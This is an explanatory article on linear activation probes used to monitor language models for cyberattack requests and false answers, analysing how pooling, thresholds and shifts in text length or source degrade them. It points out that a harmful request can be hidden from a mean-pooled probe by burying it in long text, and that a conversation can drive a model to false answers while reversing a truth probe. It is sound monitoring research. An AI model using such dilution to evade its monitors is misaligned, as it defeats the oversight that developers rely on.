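# Linear probes on language model activations when text length and source change

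## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for its data to shift?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for some property of the text, such as whether a user's request is harmful or whether an answer is false. The model already computes those activations when it replies, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that probes use about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models that do the same job about as well. This makes it practical for a company to check every conversation. Google DeepMind now uses such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main family of models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026)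 describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

Developers mostly train probes on short texts, many of them written for that purpose by another language model, and then run the probes on text from users. This text may be hundreds of times longer than the training examples, or written by people with a very different style. The probe's scores can then be wrong even though neither the probe nor the model has changed. The kind of error depends on how the probe turns text into a score.

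### From text to activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model that McKenzie and colleagues probed, has 80 layers, and each activation contains 8,192 numbers. A text of 500 tokens yields 500 of these vectors at every layer. Each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

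A probe usually reads a single layer, which researchers choose by testing different ones. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers by cross-validation (training on part of the data, scoring on the rest, and rotating the parts). Accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then slowly declined, and they used layer 31. Kramár and colleagues also used a layer from the middle of the model.

The technique comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network, without changing the network, and measured how well each classifier predicted a picture's class from that layer's activations. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block. Alain and Bengio wanted to know what information in each layer a linear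 classifier could use, and held-out pictures of the same kind were enough to test this. A probe that monitors a deployed language model must also work on text that may not resemble the text it was trained on.

### Fitting the probe

To train a probe, a developer collects texts with known labels, runs the model on them, saves the activations at the chosen layer, and reduces each text's activations to one vector x. The probe's score is w·x + b, where w holds one weight per entry of x and b is a constant. There are two common ways to find w.

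Logistic regression passes the score through the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, the sum over training texts of −log p for positives and −log(1 − p) for negatives. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred texts, many choices of w separate the training set perfectly, so developers add a penalty on the squared size of w. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use this method with up to 1,024 training texts and choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also rescales each entry of the activation to mean zero and variance one across the training texts, and applies the same constants to new text.

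A linear probe can also be computed without optimisation. Its weight vector is the difference w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the positives and μ⁻ that of the negatives. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls this mass-mean probing. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) places the decision boundary at w·x = 0, which suits activations centred on zero. For other activations, adding the bias b = −½ w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻) puts the boundary halfway between the two means.

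*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression uses every training activation, so it can find a better dividing direction when the difference between the class means (the mass-mean direction) does not separate the classes best. However, *The Geometry of Truth* found that logistic regression and mass-mean probes were about equally accurate, including on unfamiliar data, and that the mass-mean direction had more causal influence on the model's output.

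### Pooling: from many tokens to one score

Pooling is the rule that turns a text's activations, one per token, into the single score a monitor needs. Token j in a text of n tokens has the score s_j = w·x_j + b. The last column of the table shows the result of each rule for a toy text whose four tokens score −1, 0, 3 and 2.

| Pooling rule | Score of the whole text | Toy text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n)/n | 1 |
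| Maximum | the largest s_j | 3 |
| Last token | s_n | 2 |
| Rolling window | the largest average of T neighbouring scores | 2.5 (T = 2) |
| Attention-weighted | Σ a_j s_j, with a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ_k exp(q·x_k) | 2.1 (weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) |

In the last row, q is a second vector of trained weights that sets how much each token counts. Because the weights a_j depend on the activations, an attention-weighted probe is linear for each token but not for the text as a whole. Averaging the activations and then scoring the result gives the same score as scoring each token and then averaging. The order does matter for the maximum, which is taken over the token scores.

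The best rule depends on the data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that mean pooling did better than the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token did consistently poorly, while attention, mean and a method related to attention that weights tokens by their own scores did best. A developer can also train a probe with one rule and deploy it with another. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained a probe with the mean and tested it with the maximum of a moving average. Text length also affects the rules differently, regardless of content.

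### Thresholds and error rates

A threshold turns a probe's score into a decision. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, which are labelled texts kept out of training. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that look like attacks a weight of 2. The threshold stays the same when the incoming text changes.

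The false positive rate is the share of negative texts that the probe flags, and the false negative rate is the share of positive texts that it misses. Suppose four positive texts score 9, 8, 6 and 3, five negative texts score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the probe flags texts that score above a threshold of 5. It flags one of the five negative texts, the one that scores 7, so the false positive rate is 20%. It misses one of the four positive texts, the one that scores 3, so the false negative rate is 25%.

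AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has four positives and five negatives, which make 20 pairs. The positive scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A more practical measure is the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of positives the probe catches when it may flag only a set share of negatives. In the example, the probe catches three of the four positives at a false positive rate of 20%, and two if no false positives are allowed.

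A change in the incoming text might add 4 to every score. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but at the old threshold of 5 the probe would flag three of the five negatives instead of one, raising the false positive rate from 20% to 60%. Recomputing the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate on the new texts would also miss this increase, because the calculation chooses a new threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues use AUROC because it ignores thresholds. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but AUROC is an incomplete check on a monitor whose threshold is already set.

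A probe with a good AUROC can still have a mediocre detection rate. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.95 AUROC on their development datasets, but on the test datasets their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried.

### Why the training text is short and synthetic

Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that probe training data is almost always synthetic, because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts most worth monitoring. Machine-written examples come with labels and are quick to produce. McKenzie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate their whole training set in about three hours. Probes also do not need many examples. In Checkervarty's experiments on a 27-billion-parameter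 model, probes for high-stakes situations came within a few hundredths of their final AUROC after training on 80 examples.

The texts are short mainly because activations take up so much memory. At two bytes per number, one Llama-3.3-70B activation occupies about 16 kilobytes. At a single layer, a text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 16 megabytes, and one of a million tokens takes about 16 gigabytes. The harmless long prompts on which Kramár and colleagues tested their probes averaged more than 900,000 tokens. When they tried training on long texts as well, the activations did not fit into accelerator memory, and moving data in and out raised the cost of training 22-fold. The probe they selected was trained without long texts. In academic work, Checkervarty caps conversations at 1,024 tokens, and Kantamneni and colleagues truncate prompts at the same length.

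### What "source" can mean

Length is measured in tokens. Source can mean several things. It can mean the dataset, such as the MTSamples medical records or Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, both of which McKenzie and colleagues used for testing. It can also mean the author, who may be a person, another language model, or the monitored model itself. Text that the monitored model wrote is called on-policy text, and examples of its own dangerous behaviour are especially hard to get. Finally, source can mean style or format, such as the tone, the language, or whether the text is a single question, a long dialogue, or a record of tool calls.

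An experimenter can change one property of the text at a time. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, changed the language of the prompts in three of their datasets and kept the task the same. More often, several properties change together. McKenzie and colleagues trained on text generated by GPT-4o and tested on medical records, which changed the dataset, the author and the format, so a lower AUROC on the records would not be enough to tell which change caused it. Another of their test sets, ToolACE, is machine-written like the training data but differs from it in content and format.

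### Four ways for the data to change

Statisticians describe these changes with three quantities. Let x be the pooled activation of a text and y its label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. P(x) is how common each activation is, P(y) is the base rate (the share of positives), and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the activation. A logistic probe is an estimate of P(y|x), fitted on the activations that were common in training. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, classify shifts by which of these quantities change. They also complain, with some justification, that the terminology is confusing.

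In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter doubling its length limit in 2017: longer tweets about a politician became common, but a long tweet was no more likely to be favourable. The equivalent for a probe would be a harmful-request detector trained on prompts under 1,000 tokens and then used on prompts of 10,000 tokens, where a given activation is just as likely as before to come from a harmful request. The probe can still fail, because a straight boundary that fits well where the training activations were dense may be badly wrong in a region that was rare in training but is common in deployment.

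A change of base rate changes P(y), the share of texts that are positive, but not what positive or negative texts look like. It usually happens because the source changes. Curated sets are often half positive, while the share in user traffic is very different. The false positive and false negative rates stay the same, since each concerns only one class, but the share of flags that are correct changes. McKenzie and colleagues measured a 43% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Among 100,000 texts, half of them positive, a probe with those rates raises 21,500 correct flags and 500 false ones, so about 98% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of the 100,000 are positive, it raises 43 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 4% are correct.

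González and colleagues note that P(y|x) also changes in this case, by Bayes' rule. The probe is easy to correct if the developer knows the new base rate. If the rate falls from one in two to one in a thousand, the log-odds for every text fall by ln 999, or about 6.9, so the developer subtracts 6.9 from b and keeps w.

Concept shift is a change in how activations relate to labels. Suppose a probe is trained to detect attacks in general chat, where detailed talk of software exploits comes mostly from attackers, and is then used on a site that teaches computer security. Students there ask about the same exploits for good reasons, so harmless texts produce activations that came mostly from attacks in the training data. More training text from general chat would not help, because those activations would still mostly be labeled as attacks.

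Confounding begins in the training set. Suppose a developer takes the harmful examples from a collection of long prompts and the harmless ones from short chat messages. As a rough model, let the activation be y·u + z·v plus noise, where z is the length of the text, u is the direction in which harm shows up, and v is the direction in which length does. The difference of class means is then

w = u + (z̄⁺ − z̄⁻)·v,

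with z̄⁺ and z̄⁻ the average lengths of the two classes. The probe has become partly a length detector. Logistic regression offers no protection, because it too uses any feature that lowers the training loss. Test texts from the same two collections make the flaw look like skill. It comes out when deployment breaks the link between length and harm, and with it the P(y|x) that the probe had fitted. Paired examples that share everything except the property remove the second term, which is the advantage that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* claims for them.

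These categories are less distinct for a probe, because it works on activations while people label texts. Adding harmless pages to a harmful request does not make the request harmless, so a change in length looks like pure covariate shift to a human reader. But a pooled activation x is a summary, and different texts t can have nearly the same one. The relation between x and the label y is therefore an average over those texts, P(y|x) = Σ_t P(y|t)·P(t|x). When the mix of texts changes, this average can change even if every text keeps its label, so a covariate shift in the texts can become a concept shift in the activations.

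Training a new probe on labelled deployment text shows whether a linear probe can still detect the concept there. Checkervarty did this for three concepts and got an AUROC of about 0.98 for each, so the probes trained on synthetic data did worse because of that data. The conversations were no longer than 1,024 tokens, so the result may not apply to very long texts.

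## Why does a probe's score depend on how long the text is?

Length changes a probe's score in two ways. A longer text has more token scores for the pooling rule to combine, which can change the result even if no single token's score changes. The activations also change, because each one depends on all the text before it. We can work out the effect of pooling with simple arithmetic, but we need experiments to find out how the activations change.

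The same example works for every pooling rule. A text of n tokens contains a harmful request of k = 50 tokens and is otherwise harmless. Each harmless token scores s₀ = −1, and each token in the request scores d = 4 points higher, which is 3. The probe flags any text that scores above 0.

### Mean pooling

The mean of the token scores is

s₀ + (k/n)·d.

At 100 tokens, the request makes up half the text and the score is +1, so the probe flags it. At 200 tokens the score is 0, which is the threshold. At 10,000 tokens it is −0.98, almost the same as the −1 of a text with no request. Anyone can therefore hide a request from this probe by pasting it into a long document. But the score drops only because the request's share of the text, k/n, shrinks, so a text that is harmful throughout scores 3 at any length.

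Averaging also narrows the spread of harmless scores. If the scores of harmless tokens are independent with standard deviation σ, the mean of n of them has standard deviation σ/√n. With σ = 5, the standard deviation of the mean is 1 at 25 tokens, 0.5 at 100 and 0.25 at 400. The threshold is one point above the harmless average, so if these means are normally distributed, the probe flags 16% of harmless texts at 25 tokens, 2.3% at 100 and almost none at 400. A false positive rate measured on short texts will therefore overstate the rate on long ones.

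This suggests lowering the threshold for long texts. The request raises the mean by kd/n, or kd/(σ√n) standard deviations, which is 4 at 100 tokens and 0.4 at 10,000. The signal still weakens as the text gets longer, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the length.

The scores of tokens in the same text are not independent. If any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below σ²ρ. Even ρ = 0.04 keeps the standard deviation above 1 at every length. At 10,000 tokens, the request then shifts the mean by 0.02 standard deviations, instead of the 0.4 expected if tokens were independent, and no choice of threshold helps much.

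Activations at different positions in the same text are correlated. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the similarity between activations at two positions in a text by their average dot product. In the five open models they tested, this similarity fell slowly with distance, more slowly in deeper layers, and levelled off above zero. The remaining similarity comes from each text's own average activation, and only this part remained when they shuffled the token positions within each text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the 500 preceding activations account for up to 80% of the variance of the next one. Both papers measured whole activations, so the correlation along a particular probe's direction could be higher or lower. It is probably high for a property like "this text is about hacking", which stays the same for pages.

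### The maximum

Taking the maximum avoids dilution entirely. The request's tokens score 3 however much harmless text surrounds them, so the text scores at least 3 as well. The problem is false alarms. Suppose each harmless token has an independent chance p of scoring above the threshold. The probe stays silent on a harmless text only if all n tokens stay below the threshold, so it flags the text with probability

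1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.00001, this is 0.1% for a text of 100 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000 tokens, and over 99.9% for 900,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of the long harmless prompts that Kramár and colleagues used.

Keeping the rate at 1% for 900,000 tokens would require p to be about one in 90 million. If token scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. A training set of 1,000 texts with 500 tokens each has only half a million tokens, far too few to show where the highest one in 90 million lies, so the developer has to guess the shape of the distribution's tail.

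Assuming that tokens are independent exaggerates how quickly the share of texts with a false alarm grows with length. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so a passage that sets off the probe on one token will often set it off on several. If false alarms come in runs of 20, the 9 expected in 900,000 tokens amount to an average of 0.45 runs, and the chance of at least one run is 36%. The false alarm rate also differs between texts. Suppose one text in ten discusses computer security and has p = 0.0001, while the others never set off the probe. The average p is still 0.00001, but the probe flags about 10% of the very long texts, all of them about security. The formula is reasonable for predicting that longer texts will be flagged more often, but poor for predicting how much more often or which texts will be flagged.

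The MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues has several "heads", each with its own weight vector. The probe takes each head's highest token score and adds these maxima together. Different heads can detect different signs of an attack, but each head's maximum grows with text length. For independent normal scores, the expected maximum rises from about 2.5 standard deviations at 100 tokens to almost 5 at 900,000. With ten such heads, the expected score of a harmless text rises over that range by more than 20 standard deviations of a single head's token score.

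### Attention weights

An attention-weighted probe can give the request more weight than the text around it. Let a be the amount by which q·x_j, the quantity that sets a token's weight, is higher for the request's tokens than for the harmless ones. The request's total weight is then

k·eᵃ / (k·eᵃ + n − k),

and the text scores s₀ plus d times this weight. With k = 50 and a = 5, the weight is 0.89 at 1,000 tokens and 0.007 at 1,000,000. Each of the request's tokens counts as much as e⁵, or 148, harmless ones. The probe can therefore tolerate 148 times as much harmless text as the mean can: its score reaches the threshold at about 22,300 tokens instead of 200. That is a large gain, but the dilution is of the same kind.

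The table compares the three rules. The first two result columns give the score of the text that contains the request. The last column gives the chance that a maximum-pooled probe flags a harmless text, assuming p = 0.00001 and independent tokens.

| Tokens | Mean | Attention (a = 5) | False alarm, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.00 | +2.97 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −0.80 | +2.55 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | −0.98 | +0.71 | 9.5% |
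| 100,000 | −1.00 | −0.72 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −0.97 | over 99.9% |

To keep half the weight on the request, a must equal ln((n − k)/k), which is 2.9 at 1,000 tokens and 9.9 at a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for attention inside language models. It proposes replacing the softmax, the formula that turns exponentials into weights, with one that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Extra harmless text then does not reduce the weight on the request, provided the gap is large enough.

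A probe could in principle learn a very large a, but training on short texts does little to produce one. At 1,000 tokens and a = 5, the request already has most of the weight, so a larger a would hardly lower the training loss. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, suggest a similar reason for the limited gaps they found in the attention heads of Google's Gemma models. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the difference between the highest and lowest values going into the softmax averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. These gaps come from attention heads, not probes, and a few were much larger, up to 32.7, but the averages make a = 5 a realistic choice for the example.

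Veličković and colleagues also prove that, in general, if the values going into the softmax stay between fixed limits, each token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. They trained a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items, and it concentrated its weight on that item. As the sets grew beyond 16 items, its weights spread out until they were nearly uniform.

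In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe trained on short texts missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. The formula predicts this error, but Kramár and colleagues describe the opposite one, saying that softmax weighting makes attention probes flag long texts too often.

Some attention probes use a token's position directly when setting its weight. EleutherAI's version multiplies the position by a learned constant, m, and adds the result to the quantity that sets the token's weight. If training on 100-token texts gives m = 0.01, the last token of such a text counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, other things being equal. In a 10,000-token text, the same constant puts 63% of the weight on the last 100 tokens and 95% on the last 300. The score then depends almost entirely on the end of the text, although in training it depended on the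 whole text. With a negative m, it would depend on the beginning instead.

### Rolling windows and the last token

The rolling-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected normalizes attention weights within each window of 10 tokens, so the length of the whole text does not affect a window's score. A request of 50 consecutive tokens fills several windows completely and scores 3 whether the text has 100 tokens or a million.

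This protection works only if the signal is concentrated. If only one token in every ten carries the signal, a plain average over 10 tokens gives −1 + 4/10 = −0.6 in every window, and the probe misses the text. Attention within the window would fix this case. With a = 5, the token with the signal gets 94% of the weight, and the score rises to 2.8. Neither averaging nor attention within a window can add up weak evidence from distant parts of a conversation, unless the model has already combined it in the activations of some later tokens.

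The final step is still a maximum. A text of 900,000 tokens has 899,991 overlapping ten-token windows, or 90,000 that do not overlap. Averaging cancels some of the noise in single tokens, so a false alarm is rarer in any one window than at any one token, but the reduction is smaller than it would be if neighbouring tokens were independent. If each non-overlapping window has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the probe flags 8.6% of harmless texts at this length and 0.001% at 100 tokens. A wider window would reduce the noise further but would dilute requests shorter than the window.

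Kramár and colleagues also tested an exponential moving average, which replaces the fixed window with weights that halve with each token further back. About 94% of the weight falls on the latest four tokens, so this rule behaves much more like a plain maximum.

The formula for the last-token score does not include the text length n. Whether the score reflects a request made 10,000 tokens earlier depends on how much of that request the model has carried forward into its final activation. The model does this with its attention heads, and the proof by Veličković and colleagues applies to them too, so any head that attends to the whole text must spread its weights if the text is long enough. Last-token pooling therefore relies on the model to limit dilution, and the model was at least trained on long texts.

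### How the activations change

A harmless token's score can depend on its position, because the same word can have a different activation at position 20 than at position 20,000. The example so far has used a score of −1 for harmless tokens at every position.

Part of the difference comes from position itself. Most open language models use rotary position embedding, which gives attention heads the distance between two tokens but not their absolute positions. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, still found absolute position in the attention patterns of three model families and traced it to two causes. First, the number of tokens available to attend to grows with position, from one at the first token to a hundred at the hundredth. Second, the first token's representation is computed without any influence from the rest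 of the text, and later tokens pick up a trace of it. The effect was strongest in the first 5 tokens, fell to about a quarter of that strength over the next 7, halved again by the 25th, and was small after that.

These measurements cover attention patterns rather than probe scores, and the texts had only 256 tokens, but they suggest how short training texts could mislead a mean-pooled probe. The first 25 tokens make up half of a 50-token text but 0.25% of a 10,000-token one. If a model's input always starts with the same special marker, the marker's activation is identical for every text. If the probe gives that activation a score of 30, the marker adds 0.3 to the mean score of a 100-token text and 0.003 to that of a 10,000-token text, whatever the text is about.

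Context affects activations well beyond the opening tokens. Lubana and colleagues estimated that the number of dimensions in which activations vary rises steadily through a text, so the training data for a probe trained on early positions lacks some of the variation in later activations. In *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) shuffled the distant part of long texts and measured how much the activations of the final tokens changed. Most models relied mainly on nearby text. But in two models with rotary embedding, when texts were longer than those used in training, distant text strongly influenced the activations even when it was noise. Both are old models with short training lengths (1,024 and about 8,000 tokens), so this result is more relevant to texts that exceed a model's training length than to long texts in general.

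### Length as a direction in the activations

Activations also contain information about length that a probe can pick up. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models summarise sentences, then trained a small two-layer network to predict from the activations how many tokens the model had written so far. In Llama-2-7B, the predictions explained up to 99% of the variance, with the best results from the attention output of the second layer. Because the predictions came from a two-layer network, they do not show that a linear probe could predict the count equally well.

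In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on up to seven datasets, two of them artificial counting tasks. One probe predicted the length of the answer from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On the natural-language datasets, its average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length. A second probe predicted, at each token of the answer, how many tokens were left. It also did better than guessing the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

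Some of the probe's accuracy in predicting length comes from the wording of the question. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, guessing the median gave an error of 58.7 tokens, and the probe reduced this to 42.3. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary reduced it to 50.5, about half of the probe's improvement. The length direction also varies with the data. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat the median guess on another dataset in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on the counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28.

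The estimate of remaining length can also change abruptly. When the smaller model Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a fall of 0.7 tokens at similar points elsewhere. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may simply have learned a weight for the word "Wait" itself.

A harm probe's score depends on length if its weight vector w overlaps with a direction v that represents length. Changing the length z by Δz then moves the score by (w·v)·Δz, even if harmfulness stays the same. If the training texts are all about equally long, z hardly varies, so training does nothing to remove the overlap. Giving the harmful and harmless examples the same lengths would not be enough either, because the direction for harm may itself overlap with v. A developer can try to remove the length direction from the activations,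 but the uneven transfer between datasets suggests that one direction may not represent length in texts from every source.

This evidence is indirect because both papers test predictions of the length of the model's answer, or of the position within it, while a monitor on user requests reads the prompt. Neither paper measured how much a harm probe's score changes with length.

### When a direction reverses during a conversation

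The changes so far weaken a probe's signal or shift its scores, but a conversation can also reverse the signal. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic regressions to tell true from false answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The model, Gemma 3 27B, read each question followed by "Yes" or by "No", and the regression scored the activation at that answer. The main measure was the margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's score, summed over all questions. A negative margin means the probe tends to rate the false answers as more factual.

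In the first test, a user tells the model that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of the real answer. Two example questions with false answers follow. These three exchanges made the margin negative on science questions outside the training set. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both kinds of probe in another model, Qwen3 14B.

The probe may have learned to identify the answer expected in context, which matches the truth in ordinary conversation but not on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, labeled by their actual truth, to the training set and used the resulting probe for the remaining tests. They replayed two conversations written elsewhere, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it describes the powers of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same on general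 science questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic.

The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% without the prior conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. So the probe's scores favored the false answers when the model had started to give them, which is when a lie detector would be most useful.

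Several comparisons show that token count alone cannot explain this:

- General and topical questions came after the same conversation, with the same number of tokens before them, but only the topical ones reversed.
- Opposite day reversed the probe within three short exchanges.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side that the model was playing. The text only got longer.
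- A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which came from a request for ten pages, barely moved the margin. A story about a conscious language model moved it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

In the previous section's terms, this is concept shift. The true answer to a question about chakras is the same before and after the conversation, but an activation that used to indicate a true answer now indicates a false one, so P(y|x) has changed. A new threshold cannot fix this, because the ranking has reversed, and the AUROC on those questions can fall below 0.5. Mean pooling dilutes a request's effect on the score but doesn't reverse it, so a lower threshold recovers some of the loss.

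The probe may also be confounded. It may always have tracked what the model's current role would say, which coincided with truth in the training examples. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play, and the argument between the two copies supports it. They trained their probes only on general questions, asked alone or after the opposite-day prompt, so another linear direction might still separate true from false answers within these conversations. Finding one would require labelled examples from such conversations.

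The experiments cover few conversations, most of them deliberately strange. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may mean that larger models are more affected or just that the small model follows context less well. Ordinary long conversations may rarely cause such a dramatic reversal, but they give a model more time to take on a role, so such errors could become more common with length even though length doesn't cause them. Adding long but neutral documents to the training set would not fix these errors.

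## How badly do probes trained on short prompts do on very long ones?

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, set the thresholds on other short prompts, and then tested the probes on prompts that nearly filled the model's context window of about a million tokens. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. Probes with several other pooling rules caught nearly all the long attacks, but some of them flagged many more harmless prompts.

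### The task and the prompts

An "attack" here is a request for help with a cyberattack, and the probe has to recognise it from the prompt alone. Attacks are hard to monitor for because legitimate security questions, and even ordinary programming questions, can look much like them. The training set had 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens) and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

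Kramár and colleagues made each long harmless prompt from a coding request taken from real traffic, with personal data removed. They had Gemini recall GitHub repositories related to the request, kept those with permissive licences, and added the code before or after the request until the prompt was close to the maximum length. Because the requests came from the short test set, comparing the short and long harmless prompts mostly isolates the effect of the added code.

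The long attacks came from a similar process, which put the harmful request before all the code, after all of it, or just before the last repository. These requests were not the ones in the short test set, which could partly explain any difference in results between short and long attacks. Of 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 shared a request with the short training data, and removing them left 436. The test set was probably even smaller, since all but one of the published miss rates on long attacks are whole multiples of 1/231. There were 812 harmless long prompts.

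For each type of probe, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies from different random starting weights and kept the copy with the lowest error on validation data. The error measure multiplied the false alarm rate by 50 and the missed attack rate by 5, so one extra percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The validation data contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. So for most of the probes, no long prompt influenced the probe's weights, the threshold or the choice of copy.

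### Error rates at the two lengths

The table gives the main results. The two linear probes score each activation directly. The others first pass each activation through a small two-layer network, so they are not linear, but their pooling rules would work equally well with linear token scores.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
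|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

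Harder requests don't seem to explain why the mean and attention probes did so much worse on the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues asked language models to classify the same prompts, and two of them did slightly better on the long attacks than on the short ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 6.06% of the long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and 13.42%. But reading the whole text doesn't guarantee good results on long prompts, since the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of the short attacks and 55.41% of the long ones.

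### The mean and attention probes

A short request in a 900,000-token prompt is so diluted that it barely affects the mean. The mean-pooled probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of harmless long prompts. At that threshold, its decision gives a developer almost no information about whether a long prompt is an attack.

In the previous section's example, an attention probe would put 0.8% of its weight on a 50-token request at this length. The real probe did somewhat better than that suggests. It flagged about 12% of the long attacks and none of the 812 harmless prompts, so at least those attacks still scored above every harmless prompt. A lower threshold might have caught more, but it is hard to say how many because Kramár and colleagues report error rates at a fixed threshold rather than AUROC on the long prompts.

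The random starting weights also mattered a lot. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues chose using short validation data had a weighted test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 copies on the test data had an error of 1.8%. Missing 88% of the long attacks adds at least 1.5 points to the weighted error, so the best copy almost certainly caught many more of them, unless it was nearly perfect on everything else. Training on short prompts seems to sometimes produce an attention probe that works on long ones, but short validation data don't seem to show which copy it is.

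### The exponential average

The exponential-average probe comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, who work at Anthropic and wanted to stop harmless text from drowning out a short dangerous passage. They train it as an ordinary mean-pooled probe and change only the pooling when it is used. Reading from left to right, the probe keeps a running average

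e_t = ½ s_t + ½ e_(t−1), with e_0 = 0,

where s_t is the score of token t. The score of the text is the largest e_t. Code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute an average that covers only the last few tokens.

This explains why the miss rate on long attacks fell from 99.13% to 1.73% even though the probe was trained the same way. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar advantage on requests about biological weapons. With about 70,000 synthetic training prompts, their exponential-average probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier they tried, which was 0.6% of the monitored model's size.

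The false alarms come from the same property. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, each token of a 50-token request scores 3, and one stray token in the code scores 12. The running average reaches 3 during the request but 5.5 at the stray token, so a harmless text with one such token ranks above an attack. Training does little to prevent this, because the stray token raises the mean of a 500-token training prompt by only 0.026, so scoring such tokens too high barely changes the training loss.

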